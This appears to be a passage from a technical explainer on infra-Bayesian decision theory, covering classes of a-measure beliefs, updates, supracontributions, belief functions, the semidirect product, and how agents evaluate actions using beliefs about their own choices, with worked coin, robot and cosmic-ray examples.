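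Measures with different totals have the same effect, even if every b is 0. In Kosoy's example, one measure puts 3 units on outcome 0 and another puts 1 unit on outcome 1. An agent with $0.50 values a bet of x on outcome 1 at 1.5 − 3x under the first measure and 0.5 + x under the second. Its best bet is $0.25, with a worst-case value of $0.75.

C-additive beliefs can also recommend a partial bet. Suppose the agent with $2 considers a 0.6 chance of outcome 1 with b = 0 and a 0.35 chance with b = 0.5. The values of betting $x are then 2 + 0.2x and 2.5 − 0.3x, so the agent bets $1, which maximises the smaller value. The less favourable distribution gives the smaller value only when the stake exceeds $1, much like a penalised distribution in a convex risk measure.

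### Which classes survive an update

Weighted mixtures, unions and pushforwards of beliefs in one of these non-crisp classes stay in that class, and so do intersections that are proper infradistributions. Updates usually don't preserve the class. Suppose a sensor lights up with probability 0.9 if it is raining and 0.2 if it is dry, and the agent starts with the crisp interval from 0.3 to 0.6. After the light comes on, the raw update turns the two ends of the interval into these a-measures:

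| Off-event utility g | From the 0.3 end | From the 0.6 end | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.27, 0.14, 0) | (0.54, 0.08, 0) | Homogenous |
| 1 | (0.27, 0.14, 0.59) | (0.54, 0.08, 0.38) | Cohomogenous |
| 1 if it rains, 0 if dry | (0.27, 0.14, 0.03) | (0.54, 0.08, 0.06) | None of the three |

With g = 0, the update removes measure and adds nothing to b, so a homogenous belief stays homogenous. With g = 1, b grows by the amount of measure removed, so λ + b remains 1 and a cohomogenous belief stays cohomogenous. Rescaling preserves both properties.

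C-additivity generally fails because the two ends lose different amounts of measure. It holds after rescaling if every member of the credal set gives the observation the same probability, as COPY and REVERSE HEADS did with heads.

To keep to its earlier plan, an agent has to use its own utility function as g, after which the belief usually no longer belongs to any of these classes. In the last row, rescaling gives approximately (0.66, 0.34, 0) and (1.32, 0.20, 0.07). Aryal and colleagues' working agent therefore stores a scale and an offset b with each distribution.

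### Two ranges of payoffs

Infra-Bayesian work uses both a narrow range of payoffs, from 0 to 1, and a wide range of all bounded real payoffs. The narrow range suits a bounded utility function and gives the normalization a clear meaning, because the constants 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible payoffs. In the wide range, 0 and 1 are just two points on the scale, and Appel concedes that fixing their values is more arbitrary. The choice of range matters most for how the theory treats contradictions.

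Top, the largest belief, represents total uncertainty. It contains every probability distribution, and under it each payoff is worth its lowest possible value, whichever range is used. The rain bet and the dry bet are both worth 0 under top.

Bottom, the smallest belief, represents contradiction. Smaller sets give higher expectations, so bottom gives every payoff the highest value the range allows:

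| Payoffs allowed | Bottom as a set | Value of every payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | One a-measure with no measure and b = 1, in its largest form | 1 |
| Any bounded payoff | The empty set | Infinity |

The infinite value follows from the convention that the infimum of an empty set of numbers is infinity. Bottom is not an infradistribution in either range, because it gives the constant 0 a value above 0. A worst-case reasoner should ignore cases that cannot happen, and giving a contradiction the greatest possible value ensures this, because that value never makes the worst case any worse.

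Bottom also gives a natural way to describe an update that ignores the agent's plans for other observations. The agent leaves each outcome that fits the observation unchanged and sends every excluded outcome to bottom. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, this is the raw update with g = 1. If all bounded payoffs are allowed, g is infinite, and the update discards any member that gave the excluded outcomes a positive probability. This is too drastic for noisy evidence. In the sensor example, the light might have stayed off in either kind of weather, so the update with infinite g would discard the whole interval.

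Restricting payoffs to between 0 and 1 can also hide a contradiction. Suppose one forecast puts the chance of rain at 0.3 to 0.4 and another puts it at 0.6 to 0.8. With all bounded payoffs, the sets for the two forecasts have an empty intersection. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest set for each forecast contains both (0.6, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The intersection of these sets gives the conflicting values of 0.6 for both the rain bet and the dry bet, but it still gives the constant payoffs 0 and 1 values of 0 and 1, so checking the normalization would not reveal the conflict.

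Values of 0.6 for both bets would make sense if the intervals described two towns and the agent could choose which one each bet was about, since it would pick the wetter town for a rain bet and the drier town for a dry bet. For such cases, Kosoy has proposed a further generalization called ambidistributions, which describe both what an agent can control and what it cannot predict. A crisp ambidistribution is monotone and satisfies the crisp rule in the first table, but it need not be concave. The value it gives a payoff is the best of several worst cases. When posting the idea, Kosoy warned that not all the proofs had been written out in detail.

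### Losses and contributions

Gelb's series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, uses losses between 0 and 1, so subtracting a loss from 1 gives a utility. The prefix "supra" refers to upper expectations, such as the highest expected loss over a set, and "infra" refers to lower ones. For example, *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, the fourth post in the series, uses "supra" for decision processes in which a credal set describes what happens next.

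For a credal set, measuring loss instead of utility only changes the worst case from the lowest expected value to the highest. If the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, the bet on dry weather has an expected utility of at least 0.4 and an expected loss of at most 0.6. Using the highest expected loss is therefore still pessimistic. Kosoy and Appel call the optimistic counterpart, which uses the highest expected utility, an ultradistribution.

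The fifth post, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, generalizes credal sets to supracontributions, which earlier posts called ultracontributions. A contribution θ gives each outcome a number of at least 0, and the numbers add up to at most 1. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the zero contribution and is downward closed, which means that reducing any of the numbers in a member gives another member. For a loss L, the expected loss is the highest value of θ(L) over the set.

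To translate this into utilities, let f = 1 − L and let t be the total of θ. Then

1 − θ(L) = θ(f) + (1 − t)

A contribution is therefore the a-measure (θ, 1 − t). Its λ and b add to 1, so supracontributions correspond to cohomogenous beliefs. The cohomogenous belief in the first table becomes the contributions (0.3, 0.7) and (0.48, 0.32), with no b terms. The dry bet has a loss of 1 if it rains, so its expected loss is 0.3 under the first contribution and 0.48 under the second. The higher loss, 0.48, corresponds to a utility of 0.52, as in the table.

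Downward closure adds the points obtained by moving measure into b. The contribution that is 0 everywhere is bottom for payoffs between 0 and 1. Gelb interprets the missing probability, 1 − t, as the probability of a logical contradiction, and uses it to model perfect predictors. The missing probability adds no loss, so in terms of utility it counts as a payoff of 1.

A reader of the post had been using similar objects but treated the missing probability in the opposite way. Suppose a contribution gives rain 0.3 and dry weather 0.5. In Gelb's convention, the missing 0.2 causes no loss, so a bet on dry weather has a utility of 0.7. The reader treats the numbers as lower limits on the probabilities, so the missing 0.2 could fall on rain, and the same bet has a utility of only 0.5.

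Contributions are simpler than a-measures, but they cover only one of the classes in the first table. Gelb's series does not discuss updating. An agent that updated with its own utility function as g would usually leave this class.

### What a non-crisp belief says about the world

Someone who uses a credal set claims that it contains the true distribution, but there is no obvious equivalent claim for a set of a-measures. When Kosoy gave the example of a $0.25 bet, Shah asked what aspect of reality should determine a set of a-measures. It seemed to him that Kosoy had found a set to rationalize the behaviour, instead of starting from the facts and seeing which behaviour followed.

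Kosoy replied that a credal set guarantees some expected utility if the true distribution is in the set, and gives no guarantee otherwise. A non-crisp belief gives a guarantee that varies with the true distribution, so we can think of the belief as a fuzzy property, which a distribution can have to a greater or lesser degree.

In Gelb's convention, the degree to which a distribution μ belongs to a supracontribution Θ is the largest p from 0 to 1 for which pμ is in Θ. In the cohomogenous example, the distribution with a 0.3 chance of rain has degree 1, the one with a 0.6 chance has degree 0.8, and the one with a 0.8 chance has degree 0.6.

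Kosoy noted that homogenous and c-additive beliefs also allow a formal definition of membership. The guarantees follow directly from the definition of the worst case. Let v be the worst-case expectation of a payoff f, and let μ be the true distribution:

| Class | A-measure in the set | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenous | (λμ, 0) | μ(f) ≥ v/λ |
| Cohomogenous | (pμ, 1 − p) | μ(f) ≥ 1 − (1 − v)/p |
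| C-additive | (μ, b) | μ(f) ≥ v − b |

For example, the homogenous belief in the first table values the dry bet at 0.6. If the true chance of rain is 0.6, the relevant λ is 1.5, so the guarantee is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, which is exactly what the bet is worth. The cohomogenous and c-additive beliefs value the bet at 0.52 and 0.5 and give the same guarantee.

In this sense, even a credal set is slightly fuzzy when we write it as a supracontribution. For the interval from 0.3 to 0.6, the distribution that makes dry weather certain belongs to degree 0.7. Under that distribution, the expected loss is at most 1/0.7 times the worst case over the interval. So a credal set can also bound the expected loss under distributions outside it, as long as losses cannot be negative. A distribution has degree 0 only if it gives some probability to an outcome that every member of the set rules out.

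Evidence can determine the degrees. In the sensor example with g = 1, the measures had totals of 0.41 and 0.62 after the update, the probabilities of the light coming on at the two ends of the interval. Rescaling divides both totals by 0.62, so the updated distributions belong to the set with degrees 0.66 and 1. Each degree measures how well a distribution predicted the evidence relative to the best predictor in the set.

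A reader of Gelb's post noticed that contributions match the weighted probability distributions studied by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung, who also update their weights roughly by likelihood. Their decision rule, however, minimizes the largest weighted regret instead of the largest weighted loss. Someone objected in the same thread that regret-based rules of this kind do not work well with learning.

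The betting example with b = 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the agent has seen no evidence that would explain the number. Kosoy explained what such a belief guarantees in each possible world, but not why an agent should want that pattern of guarantees rather than another. The duality theorem makes Shah's worry more pressing because, as Appel pointed out in the same discussion, it lets us redescribe any monotone, concave attitude to risk as uncertainty about how the environment works. So the existence of a matching set doesn't show that the agent's caution comes from what it knows about the world. For a set that doesn't come from a credal set and later evidence, the degrees seem to be partly a choice about which guarantees matter most.

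## Four ways to describe what will be observed

An agent that acts over time needs a belief about what it will observe, which may depend on what it does. In 2021, Appel compared four types of hypothesis about these observations. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's action or policy as an input and returns a belief about what follows. A third-person hypothesis describes a world that contains the agent. It has no such input, so the agent can predict the results of a choice only by updating on having made it. Either kind can be static, covering whole histories at once, or dynamic, with a belief about the starting state and a rule for what happens at each step.

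Let A be the set of actions, O the observations, S the states of the world, Π the deterministic policies and H the infinite histories of actions and observations. □X is the set of infradistributions over X. X ⇝ Y denotes an infrakernel, which takes a point of X and returns an inframeasure over Y. It is the counterpart of a conditional probability distribution.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
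| First-person | Π ⇝ H | □S and S × A ⇝ O × S |
| Third-person | □(S^ω) | □S and S ⇝ S |

Here S^ω is the set of infinite sequences of states. The first-person dynamic form generalizes the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning of an agent that sees only part of the world's state. The first-person static form, called a belief function, is the natural one for problems in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance.

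### One coin in four forms

The coin from the earlier example has a constant bias towards heads of either 0.2 or 0.8, with no probabilities assigned to the two values. At each step the agent guesses "heads" or "tails" and observes only whether the guess was right. Two guesses are enough to illustrate all four forms.

In the first-person dynamic form, the state is the bias. The starting belief is total uncertainty between the two states. If the bias is s, a guess of "heads" is right with probability s and a guess of "tails" is right with probability 1 − s. The state stays the same.

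In the first-person static form, each policy has its own set of distributions over histories. Take the policy that guesses "heads" first, repeats a guess that was right and switches after one that was wrong:

| Results of the two guesses | Bias 0.8 | Bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Right, wrong | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, right | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0.16 | 0.16 |

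The belief for this policy contains the two columns and every mixture of them. The second guess is right with probability 0.68 in both.

The third-person static form does not start from a policy, so it also leaves the agent's guesses open and assigns them no probabilities. There are eight distinct policies for two guesses, and each can be paired with either bias, which gives sixteen distributions. The belief is the set of these sixteen distributions and their mixtures.

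In the third-person dynamic form, the state is again the bias. The next guess can be "heads" or "tails", with no probabilities assigned to the two, and the bias determines the probability that the guess is right. From a bias of 0.8, the next step can be "heads", which is right with probability 0.8, "tails", which is right with probability 0.2, or any mixture of the two.

### Conditions on belief functions

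Appel does not count every function from policies to inframeasures as a belief function. Write Θ for the function, so that Θ(π)(U) is the worst-case expectation of the utility function U under policy π. It must satisfy five conditions:

- **Bounded slope.** There is one number λ such that, for every policy, changing U by at most ε changes Θ(π)(U) by at most λε.
- **Lower semicontinuity.** If policies π₁, π₂, … approach π, the values Θ(πₙ)(U) do not settle below Θ(π)(U).
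- **Normalization.** The lowest value of Θ(π)(0) over all policies is 0, and the lowest value of Θ(π)(1) is 1.
- **Sensible supports.** Θ(π)(U) does not depend on the utility of histories that π cannot produce.
- **Agreement on the maximum.** All policies assign the same value to the greatest possible payoff.

Policies approach π if they agree with it for longer and longer. Lower semicontinuity therefore excludes a world that gives an immediate prize only to an agent whose policy would never guess "tails". Policies that first guess "tails" at step one million, step one billion and so on get nothing, but the policy they approach gets the prize. The condition allows a world that fines only the agent that would never guess "tails", because the value then drops at the limit instead of rising.

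The other conditions are less demanding. Appel describes normalization as inessential, since it only ensures that the corresponding third-person belief is an infradistribution. Appel also says that agreement on the maximum came out of the mathematics without a clear interpretation. The 2020 definition of a belief function was much more complicated. It also covered policies defined for only some histories, until a theorem showed that the values for complete policies determine the rest.

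### Joining one step to the next

The semidirect product, written ⋉, combines a belief ψ about x with an infrakernel K from x to y. The result is a belief about the pair:

(ψ ⋉ K)(f) = ψ( x ↦ K(x)( y ↦ f(x, y) ) )

For each x, the agent first finds the worst-case expectation of f over y, using K(x). It then evaluates the resulting function of x with ψ. If ψ and all the K(x) are credal sets, the product contains every joint distribution formed by picking one member of ψ and, separately for each x, one member of K(x).

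For the coin, let f be 1 if the second guess is right and 0 otherwise, and let the agent use the policy from the table. Suppose the bias is s. After a right first guess, the agent repeats "heads" and is right with probability s. After a wrong one, it switches to "tails" and is right with probability 1 − s. Going back one step, the first guess is right with probability s, so the value is

s·s + (1 − s)·(1 − s)

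The last step back is to the starting belief. Its value is the lower of the values for s = 0.2 and s = 0.8, which are both 0.68.

If the bias could change before every flip, the infrakernel for the second flip would return the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8. This is why making the coin's set rectangular lowered the guarantee to 0.2.

The same operation covers both ways of combining hypotheses. Let x be a label for a hypothesis, and let K(x) be the hypothesis with that label. We apply the operation and then drop the label. The result is the weighted mixture if ψ is a prior over labels, and the unweighted union if ψ is total uncertainty over them. If ψ is a credal set of priors, the result is something in between.

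### The order of unweighted choices

Even if K returns the same set for every x, the member chosen from that set may still depend on x, so the order in which an agent joins two beliefs can change the result.

The same problem arises in programming. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a language in which a program can flip both ordinary coins and "Knightian" coins, whose bias is unknown. Two of the paper's programs flip a fair coin and then a Knightian one. Each program returns R if the Knightian coin lands heads. Otherwise, it returns G if the fair coin landed heads and B if it landed tails.

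In one program, both branches share a Knightian coin. The possible results range from a certain R to an even chance of G and B. In the other, each branch has its own Knightian coin, so one can land heads while the other lands tails. This also allows an even chance of R and G, and an even chance of R and B. Suppose G pays 10, B pays −10 and R pays 0. The expected payoff is exactly 0 with the shared coin, but can be anything from −5 to 5 with separate coins.

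Both sets are semidirect products of the unknown and the fair coin, taken in different orders. The shared version puts the unknown first, and the separate version puts the coin first. The order matters because the unknown can depend only on flips that come before it, as with the odd-numbered bits.

Liell-Cock and Staton remove the dependence on order by naming each unknown. Uses of the same name share one bias, and unknowns with different names cannot depend on each other. Their robot example shows how much this can matter. A robot starts on one side of a road and tries to cross in two moves, first to the middle and then to the far side. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and a failed move leaves it where it was. Suppose the robot scores 10 for finishing on the far side, −10 for finishing in the middle and 0 for staying at the start.

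If the two success probabilities have separate names, the worst case is 0.6 for both, and the expected score is −1.2. With the semidirect product, the second probability may depend on where the robot is. It is 0.6 if the robot is in the middle and needs to get out, which is worth 2, and 0.9 if the robot is still at the start and would be safer there, which is worth −9. The first move succeeds with probability 0.6 in the worst case, so the expected score is

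0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−9) = −2.4

The right number depends on what the interval describes. The guarantee is −2.4 if the interval describes traffic or an opponent that can react to the robot, but −2.4 is too pessimistic if it describes the wear on two motors. An infra-Bayesian agent can express the motor case without names by putting the two unknown probabilities into the starting state, just as the coin's constant bias was part of its state.

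### Unrolling without end

A policy and a first-person dynamic hypothesis together give an infrakernel for each step, from the history so far to what happens next. Repeating the semidirect product n times gives a belief about the first n steps. But a utility function may depend on the entire infinite history, which no finite number of repetitions covers.

Appel's solution is to cut the history off after n steps, assume the worst about the remainder, and let n grow. Write K₁:ₙ for the first n steps joined into one infrakernel. For a starting state x, the infinite version is

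K_∞(x)(f) = limit as n → ∞ of K₁:ₙ(x)( h ↦ lowest value of f over all continuations of h )

Suppose the coin's bias may change before every flip, and the agent earns 1/2 if its first guess is right, 1/4 if its second is right, 1/8 if its third is right, and so on. In the worst case, each guess is right with probability 0.2. The agent's guaranteed expected reward is then 0.1 if only the first guess counts, 0.15 if the first two count, and 0.175 if the first three count, and it approaches 0.2 as more guesses are counted.

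*Proofs Theorem 1* shows that the limit exists if the infrakernel K at each step satisfies five regularity conditions, and that the infinite version then satisfies them too. Without these conditions, the limit may not exist.

| Condition | Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Lower semicontinuity | If inputs xₙ approach x, the values K(xₙ)(f) do not settle below K(x)(f) | A step whose values the belief about earlier steps cannot evaluate |
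| Slope of at most 1 | Changing f by at most ε changes K(x)(f) by at most ε | Small differences in payoff growing without limit |
| Shared compact support | For a compact set of inputs and any ε, payoffs that agree on some compact set of outputs differ in value by at most ε times their largest difference | Probability drifting off to ever more distant outcomes |
| Constants do not shrink | K(x)(c) ≥ c for every constant c | Running values that swing up and down forever |
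| Fixed maximum | K(x)(1) = 1, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 | A guarantee above the best possible payoff |

The slope condition matters because slopes multiply from step to step. If every step had a measure with a total of 1.5 and b = 0, the total after ten steps would be about 58. A total of 0.9 with b = 0 would satisfy the slope condition but break the rule about constants, because a guaranteed payoff of 1 would be worth only 0.9 after one step and 0.35 after ten.

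Credal sets satisfy the conditions on slopes, constants and the maximum because each member has a total of 1 and no b term. If there are finitely many states, actions and observations, the remaining two conditions also hold, so the coin meets every condition. The step-by-step hypotheses in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, where missing probability stands for a contradiction, also satisfy the conditions on slopes, constants and the maximum. A contribution with total t turns a constant c between 0 and 1 into tc + 1 − t, which is at least c.

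An earlier version of the theorem required every step to leave constants unchanged. Appel relaxed this so that a step could return bottom, which gives every payoff the greatest possible value. Hypotheses in which some actions contradict the state need the relaxed rule.

### Translating between the forms

Most translations between the four forms use operations that the theory already has:

| From | To | Method |
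|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Static | Repeat the step forever, then drop any states that the static form does not mention |
| Third-person static | First-person static | Update on the policy, then read off the history |
| First-person static | Third-person static | Infer the states from the history, with total uncertainty over the policy |
| Third-person dynamic | First-person dynamic | Take one step, update on the action, then keep the observation and the new state |
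| First-person dynamic | Third-person dynamic | Allow any action, without probabilities, then take one step |

Under the third-person static belief about the coin, the worst-case probability that the second guess is right is 0.2, because the agent might guess "heads" both times while the bias is 0.2. Updating on the policy that repeats right guesses and switches after wrong ones rules out the other policies and raises the worst-case probability to 0.68. This update uses the greatest possible payoff as the off-event utility, for reasons that concern beliefs about one's own actions.

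In the other direction, let Θ be the belief function and write ⊤ for total uncertainty over policies. If each state records a policy together with a history, the third-person belief D is

D = ⊤ ⋉ Θ

Its value for any payoff is the lowest value over all policies. If the state also includes things the agent does not observe, the agent must pull each Θ(π) back to the full states before taking the union over policies.

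Translating a hypothesis into another form and back does not always recover the original. Suppose a third-person belief gives the agent a 90% chance of guessing "heads". Translating it into first-person form and back replaces that forecast with total uncertainty about the guess, because the translation back makes no prediction about the agent's actions. Whether different sequences of translations give the same result depends on what the states record, which also determines how observations may depend on the policy.

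### Hidden destinies

Going from a static hypothesis to a dynamic one is harder, because the agent has to find rules of change that reproduce a given belief about whole histories. Appel avoids the difficulty by making the state itself a complete history. The starting belief is the old static belief, and each step reveals the next item:

(s₀, s₁, s₂, …) ↦ s₀ and (s₁, s₂, …)

The state is then a hidden destiny, and the only uncertainty is which destiny the world started with. This works for any third-person static belief, however strange its correlations, because the destiny can contain them.

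The drawback of using destinies as states is that the dynamics no longer explain anything. The coin has two states and one rule for guessing when its state is its bias, whereas with destinies it has infinitely many states, each a full list of guesses and results. The rule that right guesses depend on a constant bias then appears only in the starting belief. An agent could use such a hypothesis in a proof, but the hypothesis would not help it plan.

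A first-person version must also handle actions that the destiny rules out. If the destiny begins "heads, right" and the agent guesses "tails", there is no next observation to reveal. Appel's version returns bottom in this case, and this choice determines much about how a hypothesis can include predictions of the agent.

A less extreme option is to put only the environment into the starting state. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* does this for any belief function that comes from a set of environments. Each state consists of an environment and the history so far. The starting credal set contains every environment compatible with the belief function, each with an empty history. At each step, the chosen environment gives ordinary probabilities for the next observation, which is then added to the history. Every action has a defined result, and unrolling the process recovers the original belief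 function.

Other researchers have found it useful to move unweighted uncertainty to the start. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) studies an agent that faces one of several POMDPs and does not know which, as with the coin's two biases. The paper generalizes this problem to POMDPs in which an adversary chooses the belief about the starting state. Existing algorithms for robust POMDPs, a broader class, assume, among other things, that the uncertainty is rectangular and that nature can choose again at each step, so they are unsuitable or too conservative when the unknown environment stays fixed.

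### Recovering the dynamics

Hidden destinies show that some dynamic form always exists, but they don't show whether a belief about histories fits a particular, simpler set of states. Appel did not know the general conditions under which a belief fits such a set, in either the first-person or the third-person case. In ordinary probability theory, a distribution over sequences of states has a dynamic form on the same states if it is Markov, meaning that the future depends on the past only through the present state. If it is not Markov, the agent can use the record of everything so far as the state.

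The coin example shows that this fallback fails for sets of distributions. With equal prior weights on the two biases, a Bayesian who has seen one head gives the next flip a 0.68 probability of landing heads. This forecast can be made from the record of flips alone, so the bias can be left out. Now suppose there are no prior weights, and that a credal set for each flip, based only on the record, gives the same values as the constant-bias hypothesis.

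Under either bias, heads followed by tails has probability 0.16. The lowest probability of heads on the first flip is 0.2, so the lowest probability of tails after heads would have to be 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. The probability of heads after heads would then be at most 0.2. Since the first flip lands heads with probability at most 0.8, two heads in a row would have probability at most 0.16. But a constant bias of 0.8 gives two heads probability 0.64, so no such rule exists.

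Appel reported, from unpublished work, that hidden states seem to let crisp hypotheses describe strictly more situations than recorded histories do, even when only what the agent can observe counts. Appel had not yet found an intuitive reason, but the coin example suggests one. An agent with a prior can replace a fixed unknown with a forecast that changes as evidence comes in. Without a prior there is no single forecast, so the hypothesis has to keep the unknown itself. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* likewise notes that not every set of environments corresponds to a process whose state the agent fully observes.

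The same obstacle appears with only two variables. Any joint probability distribution splits into a distribution for x and a conditional distribution for y given x, but a joint infradistribution need not split into a belief about x and an infrakernel. But Kosoy and Appel proved that a belief built as a semidirect product remains one after an update, so an agent that starts with a dynamic hypothesis keeps that structure as it learns. The new infrakernel comes from updating each K(x) on the part of the evidence that concerns that x, and the new belief about x corrects for how strongly each x predicted the evidence.

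### Agents that die or forget

Appel's exact results also assume an immortal agent with a perfect memory. The states in these results consist of the agent's own policy, actions and observations, or of rules for responding to its actions, so every history belongs to an agent. A third-person hypothesis about physical states would also need functions that identify what the agent is doing, seeing and remembering in each state.

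Such functions may be undefined in some states. If the coin-guesser dies after the first flip, the world continues, but there is no second guess to update on, and a first-person belief about infinite histories has nothing to describe after that point. If its memory can fail, two different pasts may leave it with the same record, or one past may leave it with any of several records, so it can no longer carry out a policy that maps true histories to actions. An agent might still care about what happens after its death, which requires a utility function over states of the world instead of over its own observations. Appel left open how to derive the first-person view in these cases, and which third-person hypotheses an agent could learn from its observations.

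## Beliefs about one's own actions

A third-person belief does not take the agent's action as an input. To choose an action using such a belief, the agent considers each available action in turn, updates the belief on "I do this", and computes the worst-case expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest value.

Evidential decision theory uses the same procedure with a single probability distribution and ordinary conditioning. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) shows that this can fail when an agent can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that it will take $1. Taking $100 has probability 0, so the agent cannot condition on it and takes the $1. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977 that beliefs this extreme could make such an agent do anything.

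A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it take the other option. If that happens, it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, then whenever it takes the $100, a ray has struck, and it loses $900 overall. An evidential agent that knows this takes the $1. Its belief that taking the $100 goes with a loss is correct, but only because that belief keeps it from ever taking the $100 on purpose.

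Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that conditioning on an action has a more serious problem than undefined probabilities. It also brings in whatever would in fact have caused the agent to take the action, such as a cosmic ray, and that cause is irrelevant to what would happen if the agent chose the action deliberately.

### Choosing the off-event utility

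To keep to its plan after an ordinary observation, the agent uses its own utility function as the off-event utility g, as Aryal and colleagues do in their working agent. This choice is useless for comparing actions. Let L_a be 1 on outcomes in which the agent takes action a and 0 on the rest. With g equal to the utility function U, the value of a is

E[ L_a·U + (1 − L_a)·U ] = E[U]

The right-hand side does not depend on a, so every action has the same value. Appel's explanation is that once we decide to do something, we stop caring about what would have happened if we had done something else. The off-event utility should therefore not reward or penalise an action for what the alternatives would have led to. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the simplest candidates for this utility are the constants 0 and 1.

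Appel compares the two constants using a pair of distributions that give the event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that, given the event, the expected payoff is 0.9 under the first distribution and 0.5 under the second:

| Off-event utility | Event has probability 0.2 | Event has probability 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.18 + 0.8 = 0.98 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

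With g = 0, the first distribution sets the worst case because it gave the event a low probability, even though it predicts the better payoff. With g = 1, the second distribution sets the worst case. In general, if a distribution gives the event probability p and an expected payoff of v within it, the two values are

g = 0: p·v

g = 1: 1 − p·(1 − v)

With g = 1, a distribution can lower an action's value by at most p, so the agent estimates an action's consequences mainly from the distributions in which it is likely to take that action.

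The update with g = 1 is the one that sends every excluded outcome to bottom, where every payoff is worth 1. To prove this, let K be the infrakernel that does so and leaves the other outcomes unchanged. For any payoff f, the value after applying K is

E[ x ↦ K(x)(f) ]

= E[ L·f + (1 − L)·1 ]

= E′[f], where E′ is the raw update with g = 1

The second line holds because K(x)(f) is f(x) inside the event and 1 outside it. The third line is the definition of the raw update. An agent that updates on its own action this way therefore treats any world in which it acted differently as a contradiction.

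The agent must compare these values without rescaling them, because each action has its own update and rescaling the values separately could change their order. With a single distribution, rescaling would turn each update into ordinary conditioning, and the agent would follow evidential decision theory.

### The cosmic ray problem in three encodings

In Appel's version of the cosmic ray problem, the agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. If a ray strikes, it reverses the agent's choice and corrupts its later decisions, so the utility is 0 whichever way the agent goes. Appel describes this situation with three different beliefs, and updates each one with g = 1:

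| Belief | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution: 0.999 left without a ray, 0.001 right with a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Two distributions: certainly left without a ray; certainly right with a ray | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two distributions: 0.999 left without a ray, 0.001 right with a ray; 0.999 right without a ray, 0.001 left with a ray | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

The first belief traps the evidential agent, which goes left because conditioning on each action gives 0.4 for left and 0 for right. The infra-Bayesian agent values left at 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006. It values right at 0.999, because the outcome with the ray contributes 0 and the excluded probability of 0.999 counts in full.

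Under the second belief, each action has one distribution that assigns it probability 1 and another that assigns it probability 0. The latter gives a value of 1, so it is never the worst case. The agent therefore compares 0.4 for left with 0 for right and goes left, which is correct if going right does cause the rays.

In the third belief, the agent may intend to go either way, and a ray reverses its choice with probability 0.001. For right, the first distribution gives 0.999 and the second gives 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005, so the worst case is 0.5005. For left, the values are 0.4006 and 0.999, so the worst case is 0.4006. The agent therefore goes right, as it should when the rays are rare and do not depend on its choice.

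### Acting against a forecast

Under the first belief, the agent goes right because right has a high value, but that value comes entirely from the forecast that the agent will go left. Going right makes this forecast wrong. Appel calls such behaviour diagonalization, after the mathematical technique of constructing an object that differs from every entry in a list.

The forecast does not have to be extreme for this to happen. If the single distribution assigns probability p to the agent going left with no ray and 1 − p to the agent going right with a ray, then going left is worth 1 − 0.6p and going right is worth p. The agent therefore goes right whenever p is above 0.625, even though the distribution only has it going right when there is a ray, which is the worst outcome.

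An agent's beliefs about its own actions can be dangerous. Appel gives the example of an agent that launches nuclear weapons because it was confident that it wouldn't. Suppose that refraining has a utility of 0.9, launching has a utility of 0, and a single distribution gives refraining a probability of 0.99. When the agent evaluates an action, the case where it takes the other action counts as a utility of 1. Refraining is then worth 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.901, and launching is worth 0.99.

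The remedy is to avoid assigning a single probability to each action, and to include in the set, for each action, at least one distribution that makes it likely. If one distribution in the set gives refraining probability 1 and another gives launching probability 1, refraining is worth 0.9 and launching is worth 0. The agent still has an incentive to defy the forecast only by taking actions that every distribution in the set makes unlikely.

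Appel also gives a reason for Knightian uncertainty about one's own action. The agent can look at whatever forecast its beliefs produce, compute further, and then act differently. This makes the agent an adversary with more computing power than went into the forecast, and sets of distributions were meant to describe such adversaries.

Uncertainty about the action matters even more when the agent updates on a whole policy, because there are so many. A single distribution spread over thousands of policies gives most of them a tiny probability, so nearly all are worth almost 1. Small differences in probability can then outweigh large differences in expected utility. A policy with probability 0.01 and an expected utility of 0.9 is worth 0.999, while one with probability 0.001 and an expected utility of 0.5 is worth 0.9995. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* avoids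 this by starting from a belief that includes, for every policy, a distribution that assigns it probability 1.

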